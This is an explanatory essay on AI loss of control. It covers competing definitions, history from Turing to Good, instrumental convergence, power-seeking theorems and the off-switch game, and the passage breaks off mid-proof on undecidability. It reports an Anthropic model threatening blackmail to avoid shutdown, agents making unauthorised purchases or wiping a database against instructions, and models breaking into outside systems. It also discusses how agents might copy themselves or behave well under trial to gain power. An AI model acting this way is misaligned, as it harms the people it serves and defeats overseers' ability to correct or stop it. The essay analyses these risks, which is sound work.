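# Whether superintelligent systems will run amok, and why loss of control is hard to predict

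## What does it mean for a technical system to escape human control?

Loss of control, in artificial intelligence (AI), means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts find the idea implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. The worry predates the electronic computer. It intensified in July 2026, when the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations, as Veiga reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) for the Associated Press.

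Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet, but some of it arises because people use the same words for different events.

### The systems in question

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs and usually gets its abilities by learning from data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, not only by answering questions. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, gives the examples of creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person follows it, whereas an agent can carry out its own bad decision, such as making a purchase or deleting a file.

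A superintelligent system is one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which Song and colleagues define as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Writers differ on whether loss of control requires superintelligence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found that some definitions of loss of control assume superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

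### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In malicious use, the system is under the control of someone who wants to cause harm and uses it to do so. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability, where a system makes a mistake and somebody notices and corrects it. Loss of control is also a malfunction, but one where correction no longer works, or works only with enormous effort or loss.

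These categories overlap because misuse can lead to loss of control. Somebody might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control, whether from malice or from a belief that people should have less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues regard misalignment as the more common concern. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it can occur without anyone intending harm.

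Newspapers often use the looser phrase "going rogue". Veiga explains that an agent goes rogue when it takes action beyond the task it was asked to perform. This definition includes a lot of behaviour that a user can stop by closing the program's window.

### The main definitions

The opening definition follows Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition described systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether a case counted if recovery was possible but very hard and expensive. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

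Song and colleagues use the older phrase about a clear path and include two routes to losing control. People may cede control passively, as they come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising real oversight, or AI systems may actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals. Bengio and colleagues discuss only the active route under loss of control and cover part of the passive one under risks to human autonomy.

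European regulators set a lower bar, which doesn't depend on whether people can get control back. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act covers any risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The full text, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), also lists possible sources of this risk, such as deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

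Stix and colleagues tried to bring order to this by grading events instead of drawing a single line. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They then proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
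- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This figure comes from a 2011 US government threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded loss of control and four, all extinctions, were strict loss of control. None was a deviation, which is the main reason Stix and colleagues give for not counting deviations as loss of control.

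The scheme is meant to have two axes, severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so the published graph shows a single scale of cost. A system that did little damage but that nobody could remove would have no obvious place on it. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect proxy and that their boundaries are not exact.

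A different objection is that all these definitions say what it is to lose control without saying what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, on this view, however dependably it arrives. To be in control, a person or group must be able to:

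- set goals and change them;
- run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- muster enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way;
- keep the goals of subordinate parts in line with the overall goal.

Control is then always relative to who has it and at what level, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence has lost some of its ability to do its job, though no machine has taken charge of the court. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time. Defining loss of control this broadly helps identify which part of an arrangement failed, but it is less helpful for forecasting because such losses have already happened.

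### One case under five definitions

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a payment card to buy supplies. A manager orders it to stop, and it keeps buying. In a mild version, the bank blocks the card the next morning, after the company has lost $40,000. In a severe version, the agent opens other accounts and starts copies of itself on rented computers before anyone notices, and several firms spend four months and $3 billion shutting everything down.

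| Definition | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Not loss of control, since recovery was cheap | Loss of control, since recovery was extremely costly |
| Song and colleagues | Not loss of control, since the way back was obvious | Arguable: there was perhaps no clear path at first, but one turned up |
| EU Code of Practice, read literally | Loss of control, since the manager could not reliably direct the agent | Loss of control |
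| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Bounded loss of control |
| Chin and colleagues | The company lost control of its purchasing but not of its business | The company may also have lost control of higher goals, such as staying solvent |

Incidents close to the mild version have already happened. Stix and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's consent after being told only to find the cheapest option, and a coding agent that wiped a company's database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. They class both as deviations. They also argue that the EU's drafters cannot have meant to include such cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk" with a significant impact on the European market. That seems a fair interpretation, but the Code's literal wording suggests the opposite.

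The meaning of a prediction about loss of control depends on how the term is defined. Under the literal EU wording, the answer to "will there be a loss of control by 2030?" is already yes. Under the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, neither the purchase nor the wiped database comes close to counting as one. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a misbehaving agent and still reach opposite conclusions about whether humans lost control of it.

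A firm can also lose control passively. Suppose instead that no manager ever orders the agent to stop, because nobody has read the purchase records for two years and nobody left at the firm knows how to buy supplies without it. The agent never disobeys. Song and colleagues would still count this as a loss of control if the firm had no clear way to regain it, and Chin and colleagues would say that the firm's sensing had failed.

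### Why "running amok" misleads

Bengio and colleagues list several abilities as relevant to loss of control: making and carrying out long plans, producing false beliefs in people, inferring what others know, recognising a test, evading monitoring, and persuading people. A system that lacked these abilities would probably fail or get caught. They are unlike the blind frenzy that "running amok" describes. A frenzied machine might do a lot of damage, but it would also attract attention quickly and be bad at anything that takes planning.

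The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control and communication in machines, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A huge stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the factory's owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. No part of the factory breaks; it keeps doing exactly what its programme specifies after it should have stopped.

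Calling a system "purposeful" here does not imply that it has an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness. Stix and colleagues allow that a system with no misaligned goal might also cause a catastrophe through what they call a pure malfunction, if it had enough access to important machinery. That case is closer to the popular image, though most of the literature is about competent systems.

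### From Turing to Good

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces the worry that machines could escape human control back to the fiction of Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. The British mathematician Alan Turing brought it into science. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another remark from the same year, in which Turing considered turning off the power "at strategic moments". Turing thought humans should feel greatly humbled even if that kept the machines subservient.

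Turing raised the prospect but said little about how it might happen. Wiener described a mechanism, using IBM's checkers program as evidence. The program adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He granted that people might eventually understand any machine's behaviour, but argued that a machine that works much faster than its operators can finish the job before they grasp what it is doing. An off switch doesn't help operators who don't know they need to press it. His best-known warning was therefore that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better make certain that the goal they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire".

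Arthur Samuel, the engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960, four months after the journal published Wiener's article. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, from Today in Science History, reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, except for the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

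Samuel still held this view two decades later. Commenting on Wiener's work, he called the fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981).

Samuel was right that a checkers program wants nothing, but Wiener's argument requires only a badly chosen purpose and a machine too fast to stop, not a machine with a will. Samuel missed this when he disputed Wiener, and Veiga misses it when summarizing him as warning that machines would pursue "their own objectives". By allowing for "subsidiary intentions", Samuel also concedes a good deal, since a wrong purpose will yield wrong subsidiary ones. His claim that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in suits a program whose rules somebody wrote. It fits present-day models poorly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, their developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviour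 training will produce.

I. J. Good, another British mathematician, added the idea of runaway growth in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Gizmodo points out that people quoting Good usually leave out his condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to leave out his opening sentence, where he supported the project by saying that human survival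 depends on building such a machine early.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues divide the question of whether the proviso will hold into three parts. Capability is what a system can do. Propensity is how often it does what it can do. Opportunity is what its surroundings allow, including how critical the machinery it touches is, what channels it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. The purchasing agent needs all three to escape control. It must be able to open new accounts and tend to carry on after an order to stop, and somebody must have given it a card and an internet connection.

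Written as a probability, the chance of a loss of control by this route is

P(capable) × P(opportunity, given capable) × P(acts, given both).

A forecaster who estimates the three probabilities separately and multiplies them as if they were independent will get too low a number. If each is one in ten, an invented figure, the product is one in a thousand. But people give more access to systems that perform well, so opportunity may be close to certain once the capability exists, and the product is then nearer one in a hundred.

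Propensity is also hard to assess, because small rates add up. An agent that ignores a stop order once in 100,000 tasks would look flawless in a test of 1,000 tasks, but would ignore about a hundred stop orders a day if it ran ten million tasks daily. Most of those lapses would be trivial, so the forecast depends on the few serious ones.

Stix and colleagues want governments to start with opportunity because people decide how much of it a system gets. Researchers have not agreed which capabilities and propensities would suffice for a loss of control, or at what level, but a company can limit an agent's permissions today. It may not want to, however, and Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards looser limits wherever safeguards require money or time. Even someone who knew everything about a model's capabilities and propensities would still have to guess what organisations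 will let it do in three years' time.

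## Why might a highly capable system resist or escape human direction?

A system could have both the ability and the opportunity to escape control and still never do so. The case for thinking that a highly capable system might do it rests on four premises:

1. People find it hard to specify the goals they want a system to have, and hard to instil them through training.
2. High intelligence does not guarantee good goals.
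3. Many different goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.
4. A capable enough system could defeat attempts to correct it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a longer version of the argument and assigns a probability to each premise. Thorstad (2026) sets out that version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and argues against it, mainly by disputing the third premise.

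### Goals are hard to specify and to instil

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is usually a stand-in for what the developers want, so a system can score highly without doing what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a think-tank commentary, describes an agent in a racing game that collected points by going in circles and never won the race.

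Training can also give a system the wrong goal even when the reward is right. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and where there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, compares highly capable AI systems to corporations. Society wants a company to provide useful goods and services, but tells it something closer to "maximise profit within the law". This works reasonably well until the company becomes powerful enough to exploit loopholes or lobby for new ones. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio worries that a slight misalignment could likewise do more damage as AI systems grow more powerful relative to people.

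Thorstad replies that the usual examples involve very simple systems. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available, it refused for the right moral reasons. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing doesn't need to be told that curing cancer should not involve giving people cancer.

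This is a good reply to the old picture of a machine that takes every order literally, but a weaker reply to the premise itself, because a model can describe the right action when asked and still do something else during a long task. The coding agent that wiped a company's database had an explicit instruction to change nothing. Brookings also mentions an Anthropic model that sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair to avoid being shut down before it had finished its work, though it could presumably have explained why blackmail is wrong.

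### Intelligence does not guarantee good goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If this is right, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent system to work out for itself what is worth doing. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A search for effective plans can serve any goal, so a system could in principle be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

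A brilliant system might still keep a silly or wrong goal. To argue this, Bostrom first draws on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty that understanding requires. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. We may well call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

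Bostrom notes that a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Developers don't choose goals at random, and a system trained for a task may well be more likely to pursue that task than an unrelated goal such as counting grains of sand. So the thesis removes one reason to be confident that a highly capable system would be safe, but it isn't much evidence that the system would be dangerous.

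### Different goals favour the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and try to take resources, unless its designers were very careful. His reason, given in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so shutdown has very low value by the robot's own standard. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls such tendencies drives and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

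Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He identifies five things that would help with a wide range of final goals:

- continuing to exist;
- keeping one's present final goals;
- becoming more intelligent;
- having better technology;
- having more resources.

He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody has a drive to do it.

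Modest goals may not remove the problem. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if it cares about nothing else and loses nothing by using resources.

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not care whether any one copy survives, and an agent may change its own goals to make a promise credible. Acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile, particularly for an agent with powerful rivals. Bostrom also stresses that we could know an agent's instrumental goals without knowing how it will pursue them. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people while that yields more digits, then turn on them once it no longer does. A system's good behaviour while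 it is weak would then be poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

### The power-seeking theorem

Chess robots and paperclips are hand-picked examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a result that covers goals in general. They studied optimal policies, which are rules of behaviour that earn as much reward as the environment allows. A cut-down version of their main example looks like this:

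```
Start
 ├── shut down ──── Off (permanent)
 └── carry on ──┬── settle in A
                └── settle in B
```

Suppose the three end states, Off, A and B, have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, and A or B has it in the other four. An agent that cares mainly about the long run should therefore avoid shutting down in four of the six cases. If there were 99 end states besides Off instead of two, shutting down would be best in only one case in a hundred.

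Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if one branch offers a copy of everything that another branch offers, under different labels, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first branch as favour the second. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of future rewards, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula measures how well placed an agent is to achieve a goal we don't know. If each reward in the tree is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Off has a power of 1/2 and the fork between A and B has a power of 2/3.

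The theorem applies to many environments in which an agent can die or be shut down. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's normal score.

The result has serious limits as a forecast about real AI. It concerns optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but trained networks are rarely optimal and the real world is only partly observable. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and they present the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others as a conjecture.

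Another difficulty is that the number of reward functions favouring a behaviour doesn't determine how likely that behaviour is. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, developers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. Turner and colleagues grant this, but they suspect that rewards which don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

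Thorstad also considers replacing the single Off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by adding enough harmless states. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same, then counting states was never a good way to predict whether it would accept being shut down.

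On his website, TurnTrout, Alexander Turner himself has since called the focus on optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame". He prefers his later paper with Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers decision-makers from optimal to random. It replaces optimality with retargetability, roughly how easily changing a system's settings redirects it towards other outcomes. This is closer to real training, but we would still need to know which outcomes training tends to select.

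### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence on terms that seem generous to its defenders. He assumes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires and that they are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks which choices become more likely than chance would suggest.

If Sia faces a one-off decision between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the acts are. When there are more options or several stages, Gallow finds three biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her current desires.

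The last two biases come from the same arithmetic as the tree above. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that she will choose *a*. Keeping them leaves her two outcomes to choose from instead of one, so if each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this part of Bostrom's list in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

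Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Wanting more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so random desires will probably lead her to play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". Somebody asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", though it contains some grains of truth.

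Gallow's argument depends heavily on letting Sia's random desires range over every detail of how the world goes, including how an outcome comes about. She might want to calculate digits of pi but also hate interrupting her calculations to get more computers. Developers mostly train systems to achieve results, and a system that cared only about a distant result would have more reason to gather resources than a Sia with random desires. Gallow's criticism is therefore strong against the claim that intelligence alone leads to power-seeking, but it is less reassuring about a system trained for years to achieve results.

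Thorstad's main objection applies even then. He distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without always destroying their competitors. The paperclip agent has no competing values because Bostrom gave it only one goal. This part of the dispute probably depends mainly on whether trained systems would have such values, and whether they would still act on them when violating them would bring large gains.

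### The off-switch game

The fourth premise is about what people can do once something has gone wrong. Bengio notes that an AI system could copy itself to many computers and pool what the copies learn, and that it might achieve its goals by manipulating people, even without a body. Omohundro adds that a capable system treats any barrier to its goal as a problem to solve. These abilities don't matter if the system has no reason to interfere with its off switch, so researchers have looked for ways to give it an incentive to leave the switch alone.

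Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good its planned action would be. It has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by announcing its plan and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

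Suppose the robot thinks that its action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its expected payoffs are:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to a perfectly informed human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

Deferring is best because the human will press the switch exactly when the action would do harm. The benefit comes entirely from what the human knows. Deferring to somebody who tosses a coin would be worth half of −2, or −1, which is worse than switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad.

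A robot that is certain of its action's value gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts or defers to a human who never makes mistakes. If there is any chance that the human will switch it off by mistake, it does better to act.

Human error also weakens the case for deferring. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. In the original example, deferring is then worth 6 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which falls below zero once *e* passes about 43%. The robot then switches itself off, because it expects its action to do more harm than good. A robot with a rosier estimate would bypass the human instead:

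| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate above which deferring is no longer best | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

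A system is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. Bypassing the human becomes dangerous when a robot is just as confident in its own judgment but wrong.

Their own model of error is more realistic than a fixed rate, since the human mostly errs when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

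Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The term π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain or the human is more perceptive, and less reason when it has a strong opinion. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human first communicates some preferences to the robot. It finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

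A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's value, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about human wishes only from people's use of the switch. If it could learn about them in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

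The game's biggest assumption is that the robot aims to do what is best for the human. Omohundro's chess robot has no such aim, so a person reaching for the plug gives it no reason to allow the shutdown. The game shows how a system that has this aim, but is uncertain what is best, could remain correctable. It doesn't show how to give a system that aim, which is the difficulty the first premise describes.

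### Do machines have the wrong nature for this?

Some sceptics think the idea that machines might resist human direction rests on a misunderstanding of what machines are. In his essay *Will "intelligent" machines "take over"?*, Hans-Georg Stork argues that machines have no self and no volition, and that behind every machine that seems to oppress people there is "someone of flesh and blood". On this view, advanced AI is dangerous because it helps the owners of capital and the commanders of armies gain power over everyone else, and talk of machines taking over excuses those people from responsibility.

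Stork is right that people would bear responsibility, but a responsible person may still be unable to stop what they have started. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory is entirely to blame for its programme but still goes bankrupt. The four premises require only that a system selects actions because they lead to some result, whether or not we think it has volition. Stork lists ignoring the risk of "uncontrollable complexities" as gross misuse, so he is closer to the other side than his rhetoric suggests. Bengio thinks the simplest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one on purpose.

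The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines may become very intelligent but deny that this would make them powerful. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that humans gained most of theirs through technology, without much change in their brains. They argue that people can therefore withhold power from a capable system. The system would also have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, and they think judgment poor enough to turn the world into paperclips would become obvious long before then.

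This is a strong argument against stories in which a clever program takes over the world from a single computer. But it depends on people withholding power, and Bengio expects companies and armed forces to give AI systems more autonomy in order to beat their competitors. A trial period is also better at exposing a foolish system than a strategic one, because an agent of the kind Bostrom describes would behave well in minor roles in order to be given major ones.

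The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, raise a third objection, that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and has nothing to do with intelligence. AI systems did not evolve as social primates competing for status and mates, so people who fear that they will seek power may be projecting human psychology onto them. Turner and colleagues cite both men for this objection and wrote their paper partly to answer it. The agent in the decision tree has no instincts, and it avoids Off only because most rewards lie elsewhere.

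Bostrom accepts much of LeCun and Pinker's evolutionary argument. He says an artificial mind need not care about status or even its own survival, but it might also lack the sympathy that evolution gave humans. Bengio agrees that evolution gave animals their survival instinct, and concludes that nobody should design one into an AI system. The usual reply to LeCun and Pinker is that a system could seek power as a means to other goals, without any urge to dominate. This reply depends on the instrumental convergence thesis, so anyone persuaded by Gallow's criticism of that thesis should give their objection more weight. However, today's models learn from text written by humans, so they might pick up some human ambitions without having evolved.

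### How much the argument proves

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has worked on these questions for decades, draws the most pessimistic conclusion. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI considers superintelligent systems very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

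Bengio's essay, written in the early days of chatbot-based agents, makes a weaker claim. He argues that people could build a rogue AI once they know how to build superintelligence, and that major harm may follow if the AI's goals do not guarantee human well-being. He accepts the objection that "could" does not mean "will", but replies that nobody yet knows how to align such systems well enough and that caution makes sense until somebody does.

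The four premises support Bengio's conclusion fairly well. MIRI's conclusion requires something closer to Thorstad's third claim, that the systems training produces would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which the convergence arguments have not established. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, quoted in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, tries to reach MIRI's conclusion without relying on a system's desires. He asks us to imagine a random plan that would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious project, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone because of what the task requires.

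If Bensinger is right, Gallow's questions about random desires matter much less, because even a system with no desires of its own could produce a lethal plan on request. But AI systems do not pick plans at random, and developers do not pick rewards at random. A model trained on human writing will probably start with plans that people would recognise and could check. This is less reassuring as training rewards results more heavily and as tasks go beyond what people know how to do themselves.

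To avoid loss of control, Bengio would prefer to build AI with no agency, which would answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. The industry has done the opposite, and by late 2026 the leading models were working as agents, alone or in large teams.

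## Do mathematical limits make such behaviour unpredictable?

Developers would like to know whether an agent will ever do something catastrophic before they switch it on. Some researchers argue that this is mathematically impossible to know, even with the agent's complete code and unlimited time to study it. They rely mainly on a family of theorems about computer programs that dates back to 1936. A separate argument, first made by a science-fiction writer, is that nobody can predict the moves of an opponent cleverer than themselves.

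The theorems are correct, but they show less about AI than the titles of some papers suggest. The argument about clever opponents is less rigorous but probably matters more in practice.

### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 finishes, but one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, runs for ever. The halting problem is to work out from a program's code and input whether the program will finish. Turing proved that no single procedure can get this right for every program.

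Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares this to watching a kettle to see whether it will boil.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program will ever stop. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program adapted from an example of Pérez-Acle's could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping only if it finds an exception. Determining whether this program ever stops would settle the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

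*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a librarian to explain why no procedure could handle every case. The librarian's catalogue states, for every book, whether it will ever have a sequel. One author looks up her own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, so its entry for that book is wrong either way. Similarly, a program can include a copy of the supposed halting-tester, apply it to its own code, and then run for ever if the answer is "stops" and stop if the answer is "runs for ever".

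### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in the early 1950s that the same problem affects nearly every question about what programs do. He proved that for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can always finish and correctly tell whether a given program has it. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

Questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, can be easy. Questions about its behaviour are undecidable even when the behaviour is trivial. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of a program that takes a number and adds 1 to it. Suppose somebody had a perfect test for programs that do this. They could then solve the halting problem for any program X:

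1. Write a new program that first runs X and afterwards, if X has finished, takes a number and adds 1 to it.
2. Apply the test to the new program.
3. If the new program passes, X finishes. If it fails, X runs for ever, because the new program never got as far as the addition.

No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so a perfect test for harmful behaviour can't exist. Melo and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to other questions, such as whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set.

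### Cohen's contradictory virus

The computer scientist Fred Cohen brought this kind of reasoning to security in the 1980s. A computer virus, in his sense, is a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a modified one. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a detector could examine any program's code and tell precisely whether it was a virus. His proof that none could runs as follows:

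1. Suppose that a perfect detector, D, exists. Given any program, it always finishes, and it outputs "virus" exactly when the program would infect others.
2. Write a program, CV, that runs D on CV's own code.
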